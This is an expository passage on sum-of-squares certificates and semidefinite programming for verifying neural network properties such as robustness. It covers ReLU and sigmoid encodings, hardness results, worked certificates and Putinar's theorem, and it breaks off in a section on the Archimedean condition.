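# Sum-of-squares certificates for polynomial optimisation and their use in verifying neural networks

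## What has to be proved about a network, and the mathematics it needs

Verifying a neural network means proving that it behaves in a stated way on every input from a given set. For example, an image classifier might have to keep its label when every pixel changes a little. Sum-of-squares methods restate the claim as one that some polynomial is never negative, then prove it by rewriting the polynomial using squares, which cannot be negative. A computer can search for the rewriting by semidefinite programming, a well-developed kind of convex optimisation.

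A proof of this kind is possible only for a property that can be written as a formula. Nobody can write a formula for what makes a picture a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove that a classifier recognises cats. Albarghouthi (2021) makes this point in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* and turns to properties that do have a formula. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the output.

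### Robustness as a maximisation

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a feed-forward network as a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function. The most common activation function in this literature is the ReLU, which replaces a number v with max(v, 0). Three ReLUs can compute the larger of two numbers, because max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the largest score.

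Take an input x̄ that the network labels correctly, and let an adversary change each coordinate by at most ε. The allowed inputs x form a box: |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. Pick one wrong label and define the specification

f(x) = (score of the wrong label at x) − (score of the right label at x).

The verification problem is to find fₘₐₓ, the largest value of f over the box, or an upper bound on it. If fₘₐₓ is negative, no allowed change can make the network prefer that wrong label. An upper bound B is often enough, since fₘₐₓ ≤ B < 0 proves the claim. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such maximisations for each input.

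Other properties have the same form. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One property required the "clear of conflict" score to be at most 1500 whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Here f is the score minus 1500, and the allowed inputs are all encounters with a distant, much slower aircraft.

Running the network on test inputs cannot establish such a claim. Each test evaluates f at one point and so gives only a lower bound on fₘₐₓ, while the box contains infinitely many other points. Adversarial attacks choose better points by following the gradient of f uphill, but they too can only refute the claim, not prove it. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a collection of networks with deliberately planted counterexamples, shows that attacks can miss counterexamples that exist. In 22 of its 26 models,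 at least seven planted counterexamples escaped every strong attack in the evaluation. These tend to lie very close to the decision boundary. Because they were planted, the figure is a poor guide to how often attacks fail on ordinary networks, where it is usually unknown whether a counterexample exists. The report on *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which describes a version of this benchmark, notes that existing benchmarks typically lack ground truth for their hard instances.

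### Why exact answers are expensive

Computing fₘₐₓ exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks. A fast algorithm that worked for every instance would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) includes a short argument for this using MAX-CUT, the standard NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The network has one input per vertex, each between 0 and 1, and its output is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. Two ReLUs compute each term, since |a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). With all other inputs fixed, the output is a convex function of any single input, so that input can be moved to either 0 or 1 without lowering the output. Starting from any maximiser and doing this for each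 input in turn gives a maximiser made of zeros and ones. At such a point the output is the number of edges between the vertices set to 0 and those set to 1, so the network's maximum is the number of edges between the groups in the best division.

For a triangle, the network has three inputs and six ReLUs. Its maximum is 2, because no division of the vertices into two groups separates all three pairs, so the claim "the output never exceeds 2.5" is true. A verifier that could quickly settle such claims for every graph would solve MAX-CUT.

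The first hardness proof for ReLU networks, by Katz and colleagues, encoded 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-part clauses, in a network's weights. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in this proof and showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness. They also showed that every unsafe network has a counterexample short enough to write down and check quickly. If every safe network had a comparably short proof of safety, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would coincide, which few researchers expect. So no proof format, including sums of squares, is likely to give short proofs for all safe networks.

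Soltanalian studied whether hard cases depend on finely tuned weights by adding independent random noise, with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), to every weight and bias. Even with this noise, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP efficiently. The theorem concerns worst-case starting networks and does not imply that typical trained ones are hard to verify.

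In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The obvious exact method lists every region on which the network is linear. For a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and n hidden neurons, its running time grows roughly like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. They also showed that this method is essentially optimal under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of satisfiability.

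### Complete and incomplete verifiers

These results leave two kinds of tool. Both have to be sound, meaning that they never certify a false claim.

Given enough time, a complete verifier returns a proof or a counterexample for every instance. Such verifiers usually start from the fact that a ReLU network becomes linear once one fixes, for every ReLU, whether its input is negative. Each combination of choices leaves a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, but n ReLUs can give up to 2ⁿ combinations. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 ReLUs each, far too many to list every case. Their algorithm postponed the choices and often avoided them, which let them prove several properties, though the worst case remained exponential.

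An incomplete verifier may fail to give an answer, but its running time is predictable. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes this trade-off as replacing a worst-case exponential search with a polynomial-time relaxation. The relaxation maximises f over a larger set of points, chosen to make the problem easy, so its optimal value B is at least fₘₐₓ. If B is negative, the claim holds. Otherwise the verifier returns no verdict, because the nonnegative value may come from the network or only from the points that the relaxation added.

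In the triangle network, for example, each of the three terms |xᵢ − xⱼ| is at most 1, so their sum is at most 3. This bound is correct, but it does not prove that the output stays below 2.5. A better relaxation has to account for the fact that the three terms share their inputs.

Sum-of-squares methods with a fixed limit on degree are incomplete in this sense. Froese and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time relaxation can stay within a fixed factor of the true maximum on all ReLU networks, so there will always be networks on which the bounds are poor. Experiments are needed to find out how good the bounds are on the networks people actually train.

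### Polynomials, Gram matrices and semidefinite programs

A polynomial is a sum of monomials, such as 3x²y, and its degree is the largest total exponent of any monomial in it (3x²y has degree 3). The ReLU is not a polynomial, but polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph exactly, so verification can be stated as a problem about polynomials. Proving f ≤ B then means proving that B − f is never negative.

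Deciding whether a polynomial is never negative is NP-hard in general, according to JuMP's optimisation software guide, *Sum-of-Squares Programming*. A more manageable question is whether the polynomial is a sum of squares (SOS), meaning that it equals q₁² + q₂² + … for some polynomials q₁, q₂, and so on. A sum of squares is never negative, and anyone can check that the polynomial equals a given sum by multiplying out the squares.

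The search for the squares uses positive semidefinite matrices. A symmetric matrix Q is positive semidefinite if vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. This holds exactly when Q has no negative eigenvalue, and also exactly when Q = LᵀL for some matrix L. A semidefinite program (SDP) optimises a linear function of the entries of such a matrix, subject to linear equations on those entries. Linear programs are the special case in which the matrix is diagonal.

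Let p be a polynomial of degree 2d, and let z be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d. Then p is SOS exactly when there is a positive semidefinite matrix Q with

p = zᵀQz.

Such a Q is a Gram matrix of p. If Q is positive semidefinite, it can be written as LᵀL, so p = (Lz)ᵀ(Lz). This is the sum of the squares of the entries of Lz, each of which is a polynomial. Conversely, if p = q₁² + q₂² + …, then no qₖ can have degree above d, because the leading terms of squares cannot cancel one another. Each qₖ therefore equals cₖᵀz for some coefficient vector cₖ, and the matrix Q = c₁c₁ᵀ + c₂c₂ᵀ + … is positive semidefinite and satisfies p = zᵀQz.

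Parrilo, whose doctoral thesis of 2000 is one of the founding texts of the subject, gives a small example:

p(x, y) = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴.

Every term has degree 4, so the monomials of degree exactly 2 are enough: z = (x², y², xy). The monomial x²y² arises in two ways, as x² times y² and as xy times xy, and this leaves one free number λ in the Gram matrix. Its rows are

(2, −λ, 1)
(−λ, 5, 0)
(1, 0, 2λ − 1).

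Every value of λ gives the same polynomial, because the two contributions of λ to x²y² cancel. The choice λ = 0 puts −1 on the diagonal, so that matrix is not positive semidefinite, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that p is not SOS. The matrix is positive semidefinite for every λ from about 0.77 to 3. At λ = 3 it has rank two and gives two squares:

p = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

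Finding a suitable λ is a semidefinite program with one unknown. Larger problems have many more unknowns, but they still require a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy linear equations that match the coefficients.

The bound B can be one of the unknowns too, because B − f depends linearly on B. The program then looks for the smallest B that makes B − f SOS. Another of Parrilo's examples, with the sign changed to make it a maximisation, is f = −x₁⁴ + (2x₂x₃ + 1)x₁² − x₂²x₃² − 2x₂x₃ − 2. Here

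−1 − f = x₁² + (1 − x₁² + x₂x₃)²,

so f never exceeds −1. It equals −1 at the point (0, 1, −1), and the bound is therefore exact.

### A polynomial that is never negative and not a sum of squares

The method can also fail on a true claim. The standard example is Motzkin's polynomial,

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y².

The arithmetic mean of three nonnegative numbers is at least their geometric mean. The numbers x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 have product x⁶y⁶, so their geometric mean is x²y². This gives (x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1)/3 ≥ x²y², so M is never negative.

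Suppose M were a sum of squares of polynomials qₖ, each of degree at most 3. Setting y = 0 gives M(x, 0) = 1, so every qₖ(x, 0) must be constant, which rules out the monomials x, x² and x³. Setting x = 0 rules out y, y² and y³ in the same way. Each qₖ then contains only 1, xy, x²y and xy². Among products of two of these, only xy times xy gives x²y², so the coefficient of x²y² in the sum of squares is a sum of squared numbers and cannot be negative. In M that coefficient is −3, a contradiction. The same argument holds if any constant is added to M, so the search for a bound returns no finite value, although the true minimum of M is 0.

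In milder failures, the method gives a valid but loose bound, much as an incomplete verifier does. The polynomial −x⁴ − x² − z⁶ + 3x²z², a close relative of −M, has a maximum of 0. Parrilo computed that the best upper bound a plain sum of squares can prove for it is 729/4096, or about 0.178. This method therefore cannot prove the true claim that the polynomial never exceeds 0.1.

Allowing a more elaborate certificate can close the gap. Parrilo multiplied M by x² + y² + 1, which is always positive, and found that the product is a sum of five squares:

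(x² + y² + 1)M = (x²y − y)² + (xy² − x)² + (x²y² − 1)² + ¼(xy³ − x³y)² + ¾(xy³ + x³y − 2xy)².

The price is degree 8 where M has degree 6, and higher degree means a larger semidefinite program.

### A short history

The question of which nonnegative polynomials are sums of squares goes back to 1885, when Hermann Minkowski argued at his thesis defence that some are not. David Hilbert, one of the examiners, proved this in 1888 (Blekherman, Sinn and colleagues, *Sums of Squares*). He showed that every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares in exactly three cases: polynomials in one variable, quadratic polynomials, and polynomials of degree 4 in two variables. His proof gave no explicit counterexample, and Motzkin published the first in 1967. Naum Shor brought sums of squares into optimisation in 1987 with a relaxation based on quadratic functions. In 1993 Mihai Putinar proved the theorem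 that guarantees certificates on suitably bounded sets. Parrilo's thesis and Lasserre's *Global Optimization with Polynomials and the Problem of Moments* (2001) then developed the systematic use of a hierarchy of semidefinite programs of increasing degree. *The sum-of-squares hierarchy and the proofs-to-algorithms paradigm* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, attributes the hierarchy to independent work by Shor, Parrilo, Yurii Nesterov and Lasserre. The first relaxation of this family for ReLU networks followed in 2018.

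## Writing the network and the claim as polynomial constraints

To use a sum-of-squares method, one first describes the network, the allowed inputs and the claim with polynomial equations and inequalities. The points that satisfy all of them form the feasible set K, and verification becomes maximising a polynomial over K. This description can be exact for ReLU networks, but with sigmoid or tanh activations K usually contains points that the network can never produce, which can make the bound too loose to be useful.

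### A single ReLU

Let v be a neuron's pre-activation, meaning the number that enters the activation function, and let x be the neuron's output. Then x = max(v, 0) exactly when

x ≥ 0,  x − v ≥ 0,  x(x − v) = 0.

The equation forces x to be either 0 or v, and the inequalities force it to be at least as large as both, so x is the larger of the two. All three constraints are necessary. Without x ≥ 0, the point v = x = −1 would be allowed, and without x ≥ v, the point v = 1, x = 0 would be allowed. Without the equation, x could be any number greater than or equal to max(0, v).

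Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, built their relaxation for ReLU networks on this encoding. The same idea covers the leaky ReLU, whose slope for negative inputs is small and positive instead of zero. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, encode any function x = max(αv, βv) as x ≥ αv, x ≥ βv and (x − αv)(x − βv) = 0.

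### Layers, inputs and the specification

Write u for the network's input, v for the vector of pre-activations, x for the vector of ReLU outputs and y for the scores. A network with one hidden layer satisfies

v = Wu + b,  y = Ax + a,

where W and A are weight matrices and b and a are biases. These equations are affine (linear plus a constant), so they are already polynomial. A deeper network has one such equation and one set of ReLU constraints for each hidden layer, with the previous layer's outputs in place of u.

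If each input uᵢ may differ from a reference value ūᵢ by at most ε, the resulting box can be written with two linear inequalities per input, uᵢ − ūᵢ + ε ≥ 0 and ūᵢ + ε − uᵢ ≥ 0. The quadratic inequality ε² − (uᵢ − ūᵢ)² ≥ 0 describes the same interval, but the two forms can lead to different bounds at a fixed degree. A ball of radius ε needs only the inequality ε² − Σ(uᵢ − ūᵢ)² ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues also treat polytopes, ellipsoids and zonotopes. A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map, so it can be encoded by using the cube's coordinates as the input variables.

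The robustness specification is a difference of two scores, so it is linear in y. Other claims may involve several linear conditions, for instance that the output lies in a polytope. For a polytope, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification*, solve one program for each face.

For example, the triangle network computes the sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over the three pairs of inputs, where each input is between 0 and 1. Its encoding has 16 variables: three inputs, six pre-activations (u₁ − u₂, u₂ − u₁ and so on), six ReLU outputs and one score. The bounds on the inputs give 6 linear inequalities, and the ReLUs give 12 more. The 13 equations are one quadratic equation for each ReLU, six affine equations that define the pre-activations and one that defines the score.

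### Removing neurons before building the program

Many ReLUs in a trained network have a pre-activation v that never changes sign over a small input box. If v is never positive there, the output is always 0, and if v is never negative, the output equals v. In either case the neuron is decided, and its three constraints reduce to a single affine equation. Only undecided neurons, for which v can be negative or positive, need the quadratic equation.

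To find decided neurons, a verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on every pre-activation. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives the range of neuron j as

Wⱼū + bⱼ ± ε‖Wⱼ‖₁,

where Wⱼ is the neuron's row of weights and ‖Wⱼ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. This range is exact, because each input can move independently in whichever direction raises or lowers vⱼ. In the triangle network every pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so all six neurons are undecided. Now suppose u₁ is restricted to [0.8, 1] and u₂ to [0, 0.3]. Then u₁ − u₂ is at least 0.5, which decides two of the six neurons. The objective becomes (u₁ − u₂) plus the outputs of the four others.

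In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) write out this reduction for any network with one hidden layer. They delete the neurons that are always inactive and fold those that are always active into the affine part of the objective, which leaves the true maximum unchanged.

In later layers, interval arithmetic applies the ReLU to both ends of each neuron's range and repeats the calculation. The ranges then become too wide, because the method treats neurons as independent even when they share inputs. Suppose the triangle network had a second-layer neuron with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where x₁ = max(u₁ − u₂, 0) and x₂ = max(u₂ − u₁, 0). Interval arithmetic allows x₁ and x₂ to be 1 at the same time, so it gives an upper bound of 0.5 and leaves the neuron undecided. But x₁ + x₂ = |u₁ − u₂|, which never exceeds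 1, so the neuron is always inactive.

Linear bounds can detect this. On the range from −1 to 1 the graph of the ReLU lies below the line (v + 1)/2, so

x₁ ≤ (u₁ − u₂ + 1)/2 and x₂ ≤ (u₂ − u₁ + 1)/2.

Adding these cancels the inputs and leaves x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so the pre-activation is at most −0.5. CROWN, a widely used method, carries linear bounds of this kind through all the layers. Newton and Papachristodoulou mostly describe interval arithmetic for this step, and note that CROWN can give better bounds but takes longer.

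Verification remains sound when the bounds are loose, but more neurons stay undecided, which makes the program larger than necessary. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) remove inactive neurons using α-CROWN, a refinement that also optimises the slopes of the linear bounds. They point out that no fast method can find every inactive neuron, and that finding them all would be almost as hard as the original verification problem.

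### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) and tanh involve exponentials, and no finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities describes their graphs exactly. The usual substitute comes from control theory and encloses the graph between two lines. Let φ be the activation function, with φ(0) = λ. Newton and Papachristodoulou say that φ lies in the sector [α, β] if x = φ(v) satisfies

(x − (αv + λ))((βv + λ) − x) ≥ 0 for every v.

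The product is nonnegative exactly when x lies between the lines αv + λ and βv + λ, whichever of them is higher. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at v = 0 and its slope is never more than 0.25, so it satisfies

(x − 0.5)(0.25v + 0.5 − x) ≥ 0.

The ReLU also lies in a sector, [0, 1], but Fazlyab and colleagues observe that it lies on the sector's boundary. An equation can therefore replace the inequality, and the two linear constraints remove the parts of the boundary that are not on the ReLU's graph. The sigmoid runs through the interior of its sector, so it still needs the inequality. At v = 2, for example, the sigmoid is about 0.88, while the sector allows any x from 0.5 to 1.

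Newton and Papachristodoulou tighten the enclosure by intersecting two sectors. They choose a point vₘ > 0 and draw two lines through (vₘ, φ(vₘ)). One touches the sigmoid at a point a further to the left, which they find by solving numerically

φ(a)(1 − φ(a)) = (φ(vₘ) − φ(a))/(vₘ − a).

The left side is the sigmoid's slope at a, and the right side is the slope of the line joining the graph's points at a and vₘ. The other line meets the graph at the upper end of the pre-activation range. These two lines form the right sector, and the same construction at −vₘ gives the left one. For pre-activations between −4 and 4 and vₘ = 1, a is near −0.49. At v = 2 the two sectors together allow x from about 0.81 to 0.97, less than a third of the earlier range. Using two sectors doubles the number of sector inequalities. The same construction works for tanh.

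Bounds on a pre-activation v can tighten the constraint on tanh(v) even when they don't determine the sign of v. If v stays between −1 and 1, tanh(v) lies between 0.76v and v, so Fazlyab and colleagues can use the sector [0.76, 1] instead of [0, 1].

Even a narrow enclosure usually leaves some error that raising the certificate's degree cannot remove, because the certificate proves its bound at every point of K, including points the network never reaches. Suppose two sigmoid neurons have the same pre-activation v, anywhere between −4 and 4, and the output is y = x₁ − x₂. The true output is always 0, but with the single sector and interval bounds on x₁ and x₂, K contains the point v = 2, x₁ = 0.98, x₂ = 0.5, so no certificate of any degree can prove an upper bound on y below 0.48. The double sector lowers this limit to about 0.15.

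A better description of the activation function can remove it. The slope of the sigmoid lies between 0 and 0.25, which gives a constraint on any pair of neurons:

(xᵢ − xⱼ)(0.25(vᵢ − vⱼ) − (xᵢ − xⱼ)) ≥ 0.

When vᵢ = vⱼ this becomes −(xᵢ − xⱼ)² ≥ 0, so the outputs must be equal, which removes the false bound in the example. Fazlyab and colleagues use such slope constraints and report that they help considerably in deep networks. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave them out because a pair may link distant layers and n neurons have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for a thousand neurons.

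Another option is to change the activation function itself. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose a replacement for softplus, the smooth relative of the ReLU given by ln(1 + eᵛ). Their function satisfies x ≥ 0, x ≥ v and x(x − v) = c for a positive constant c. Setting c = 0 would give back the ReLU. Their replacement for tanh is cv/√(1 + c²v²), which polynomials also describe exactly:

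vx ≥ 0,  x²(1 + c²v²) = c²v².

The second equation has degree 4, so a certificate that uses it must have degree at least 4. A network trained with these functions has no enclosure error. For a network that already uses the true tanh, the same authors add a small bounded error variable. This makes the description an enclosure again, but it does not require passing bounds from layer to layer.

### A proof that the feasible set is bounded

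Putinar's theorem guarantees that the bounds approach the maximum over K as the degree grows, provided the constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition, which is stronger than K being bounded. The condition requires an algebraic proof of boundedness: for some number R, the polynomial R minus the sum of the squares of all the variables must equal a sum of squares, plus sums of squares times the inequality polynomials, plus arbitrary polynomials times the equation polynomials.

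ReLU networks with bounded inputs satisfy it, and one can build the proof layer by layer. A ball or a quadratic box constraint already bounds the squares of the inputs. For linear constraints on an input between −1 and 1, the identity

1 − u² = ½(1 + u)²(1 − u) + ½(1 − u)²(1 + u)

does the job, since each term is a square times one of the constraints. Other intervals follow by shifting and rescaling.

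A pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a bound on their squares gives a bound on v². With two inputs and no bias, the proof is

(w₁² + w₂²)(u₁² + u₂²) − (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂)² = (w₁u₂ − w₂u₁)².

More inputs add more squares of the same form, and a bias counts as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1.

It remains to pass from v to x. When x(x − v) = 0, expanding the squares gives x² + (x − v)² = v², so x² cannot exceed v². As an identity between polynomials,

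v² − x² = (x − v)² − 2x(x − v),

which is a square plus a multiple of the ReLU equation. Any bound on v² therefore carries over to x². The outputs x then serve as the inputs to the next layer, and the argument repeats up to the scores. Adding the bounds for all variables gives R.

The single sigmoid sector has a similar identity:

v²/16 − (x − ½)² = (v/4 + ½ − x)² + 2(x − ½)(v/4 + ½ − x).

The last term is twice the sector constraint, so a bound on v again bounds x. In this case Putinar's theorem guarantees that the sum-of-squares bounds converge to the maximum over the enclosure, which may be larger than the network's maximum.

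In *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) instead add the inequality R − ‖z‖² ≥ 0 directly, where z is the vector of all variables and R is large enough that every point of K satisfies it. The condition then holds immediately, whatever the activation function.

### Choosing between equivalent encodings

The same network has many exact encodings, which can lead to programs of very different sizes. One choice is whether to keep the affine variables. Azuma and colleagues start from a formulation that keeps u, v, x and y, giving n₀ + 2n₁ + n₂ variables for n₀ inputs, n₁ hidden neurons and n₂ outputs. Raghunathan and colleagues substitute Wu for v (omitting biases in their exposition) and keep only the inputs and the ReLU outputs.

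If the program uses all monomials up to a given degree, this substitution makes it smaller without changing the bound. Replacing v by Wu + b in a certificate for the full set of variables gives a certificate of no higher degree in the reduced variables. Conversely, adding multiples of the affine equations turns a certificate in the reduced variables into one for the full set.

The encoding of the triangle network can be reduced further because its ReLUs come in opposite pairs. Since max(v, 0) − max(−v, 0) = v, one output in each pair determines the other, and the constraints on the two become identical. The counts below are for the full box, with two linear inequalities per input. The last column gives the number of monomials of degree at most 2, which is the number of rows in the Gram matrix for a degree-4 certificate.

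| Encoding of the triangle network | Variables | Inequalities | Equations | Monomials of degree ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables kept | 16 | 18 | 13 | 153 |
| Pre-activations and score eliminated | 9 | 18 | 6 | 55 |
| Opposite ReLUs merged as well | 6 | 12 | 3 | 28 |

The other main choice is whether to add redundant constraints, which already hold at every point of K. They do not change the true maximum, but they give the certificate more terms at a fixed degree, so the optimal bound can improve and cannot get worse. A common example is a pair of bounds l ≤ x ≤ h on a hidden neuron's output, written as (x − l)(h − x) ≥ 0. The slope constraints are also redundant for ReLU networks, since the ReLU encoding is exact, and Fazlyab and colleagues include them to tighten their relaxation. Extra constraints require more time and memory, and Ueda and colleagues found that bounds on hidden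 neurons can make the semidefinite program for a deep network harder to solve reliably.

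## Proving a bound with squares: quadratic modules, ideals and their truncations

If γ − f is a sum of squares, then f ≤ γ at every point. The bound only needs to hold on the feasible set K, so the certificate can use the constraints as well as squares.

### The certificate and its degree limit

Suppose the constraints g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₘ ≥ 0 and h₁ = 0, …, hᵣ = 0 define K. The quadratic module M(g) contains every polynomial of the form

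s₀ + s₁g₁ + … + sₘgₘ,

where each s is a sum of squares. The ideal I(h) contains every polynomial of the form t₁h₁ + … + tᵣhᵣ, where the t's can be any polynomials. A certificate for γ is an identity

γ − f = s₀ + s₁g₁ + … + sₘgₘ + t₁h₁ + … + tᵣhᵣ,

which places γ − f in M(g) + I(h). At a point of K, each sⱼgⱼ is a product of two nonnegative numbers and each tₖhₖ is zero. The right side is therefore nonnegative, so f ≤ γ on all of K.

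A computer can search over only finitely many unknowns, so the degree needs a limit. For a relaxation order ω, the truncated quadratic module M_ω(g) contains the expressions in which s₀ and every product sⱼgⱼ have degree at most 2ω. The truncated ideal I_ω(h) puts the same limit on every tₖhₖ. The limit applies to each term, not just the sum. For example, a polynomial of degree 2 may have a certificate with terms of degree 3 whose cubic parts cancel, but the truncation at order 1 excludes that certificate.

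Azuma and colleagues write γ^(ω) for the best bound at order ω, the infimum of all γ for which γ − f lies in M_ω(g) + I_ω(h). Finding it is a semidefinite program, as for a plain sum of squares, but with one Gram matrix for each s and free coefficients for each t. A certificate of order ω is also a certificate of order ω + 1, so the bounds never increase with ω, and they never fall below the true maximum.

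### One neuron by hand

Take a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation v lies between −1 and 1, and write the interval as 1 − v² ≥ 0. The other constraints are x ≥ 0, x − v ≥ 0 and x(x − v) = 0. Then

(1 + v)/2 − x = ¼(1 + v − 2x)² + ¼(1 − v²) − x(x − v).

To check this, expand the square:

¼(1 + v − 2x)² = ¼ + ½v + ¼v² − x − vx + x².

Adding ¼ − ¼v² removes the v² term and leaves ½ + ½v − x − vx + x². Subtracting x² − vx then leaves ½ + ½v − x, which is the left side. The multiplier of 1 − v² is the constant ¼, and the multiplier of the equation is −1. The certificate does not use the constraints x ≥ 0 and x − v ≥ 0. Every term has degree 2, so the certificate has order 1.

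It proves that x ≤ (1 + v)/2. The line x = (1 + v)/2 passes through the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (v, x) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1), and is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. This relaxation, which is standard in verifiers based on linear programming, replaces each undecided ReLU with the smallest triangle containing its graph. The other two edges are given by the constraints x ≥ 0 and x ≥ v, so order 1 proves everything that the triangle relaxation gives for this neuron.

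The bound is exact at both ends of the graph, so the left side is zero there. The terms on the right are nonnegative at these two points, so each must also be zero, and 1 + v − 2x and 1 − v² do both vanish there. This requirement helps when looking for an exact certificate by hand, because it restricts which squares and constraints can appear.

Adding (1 − v)/2 = ¼(1 − v)² + ¼(1 − v²) to the identity gives a bound on x alone:

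1 − x = ¼(1 − v)² + ¼(1 + v − 2x)² + ½(1 − v²) − x(x − v).

So order 1 also proves x ≤ 1, which is the true maximum.

### The same set with different generators

If the same interval is described instead by the two linear constraints 1 − v ≥ 0 and 1 + v ≥ 0, the set K is unchanged, but order 1 no longer gives any finite bound on x. A sum of squares has even degree, so under a degree limit of 2 the multiplier of a linear constraint can only be a nonnegative constant.

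To see why this is too weak, let v equal 2R or −2R with probability ½ each, and let x = max(v, 0). Suppose x ≤ γ had an order-1 certificate, and take the average of both sides. Since v has average 0, nonnegative constant multiples of 1 − v and 1 + v have nonnegative averages. So do the squares and the terms from x ≥ 0 and x − v ≥ 0, and the ReLU equation contributes zero. Hence γ is at least the average of x, which is R. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no γ works. At order 1, the linear constraints only keep the average of v between −1 and 1, so v itself can take values far outside that range.

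Order 2 repairs this. The identity that bounded the inputs in the Archimedean proof, written as

2(1 − v²) = (1 − v)²(1 + v) + (1 + v)²(1 − v),

has terms of degree 3 on the right, which order 2 allows. Substituting it into the one-neuron certificate proves the upper edge again, at the price of a larger program. Going the other way costs nothing, since 1 − v = ½(1 − v)² + ½(1 − v²) has order 1. A verifier working at order 1 should therefore prefer the quadratic form.

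Even the quadratic form gives the triangle's upper edge at order 1 only when the interval is symmetric about zero. Let v lie between −3 and 1, so that the upper edge is x ≤ (v + 3)/4. With the interval written as (v + 3)(1 − v) ≥ 0, the best order-1 bound on x − v/4 is 7/8, although the true maximum is 3/4. Adding the redundant constraint x(1 − x) ≥ 0, which follows from 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, closes the gap:

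(v + 3)/4 − x = ((v + 3)/4 − x)² + (1/16)(v + 3)(1 − v) + ½x(1 − x) − ½x(x − v).

### Putinar's theorem

Putinar's theorem gives conditions under which a high enough order always suffices. If M(g) + I(h) contains R − ‖z‖² for some number R, where z is the vector of all variables (the Archimedean condition), then every polynomial that is strictly positive on K belongs to M(g) + I(h).

Nie and Schweighofer (2008, *On the complexity of Putinar's Positivstellensatz*) credit Lasserre with being the first to read this as a statement about convergence. Let fₘₐₓ be the maximum of f over K and take any ε > 0. The polynomial fₘₐₓ + ε − f is strictly positive on K, so it has a certificate of some finite degree. From the corresponding order onwards, γ^(ω) is at most fₘₐₓ + ε. Since ε is arbitrary, the bounds fall to fₘₐₓ as ω grows. The theorem does not specify how large ω has to be.

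A short proof in Laurent (2008), *Sums of Squares, Moment Matrices and Optimization over Polynomials*, shows where each condition enters. Write M for M(g) + I(h) and let p = γ − f be strictly positive on K. The Archimedean condition implies that p + k lies in M for some constant k ≥ 0, which is a crude first bound, f ≤ γ + k. The proof then uses positivity to find a polynomial q in M and a number N > 0 such that N − q is a sum of squares and qp − 1 lies in M. This step relies on Zorn's lemma and gives no construction. The rest is one identity:

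p + k − 1/N = (1/N)·[(N − q)(p + k) + (qp − 1) + kq].

Each of the three terms in the bracket lies in M, so the provable bound drops from γ + k to γ + k − 1/N. Repeating the step removes k altogether. Each repetition multiplies by N − q, so the degree of the certificate can grow.

If p were zero at some point of K, then qp − 1 would equal −1 there and could not lie in M, so the proof needs strict positivity. The theorem needs it too. Take f = v² and the single constraint (1 − v²)³ ≥ 0, which describes the interval from −1 to 1 in an awkward way. The maximum is 1, but a certificate for γ = 1 would read

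1 − v² = s₀ + s₁(1 − v²)³.

At v = 1 this forces s₀ to be zero. A sum of squares can only have zeros of even multiplicity, so (1 − v)² divides s₀ and hence the whole right side. But it does not divide 1 − v². The bounds fall towards 1 but never reach it. With the constraint written as 1 − v² ≥ 0, the bound is exact at order 1.

Under Putinar's condition, every bound that holds with some slack has a certificate. If the maximum of f is −0.02, for example, then f ≤ −0.01 has a certificate, but the exact bound f ≤ −0.02 may not.

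### When boundedness is not enough

K can be bounded without the Archimedean condition holding. Laurent gives a family of examples, the smallest of which is the region of the plane where

x ≥ ½,  y ≥ ½,  xy ≤ 1.

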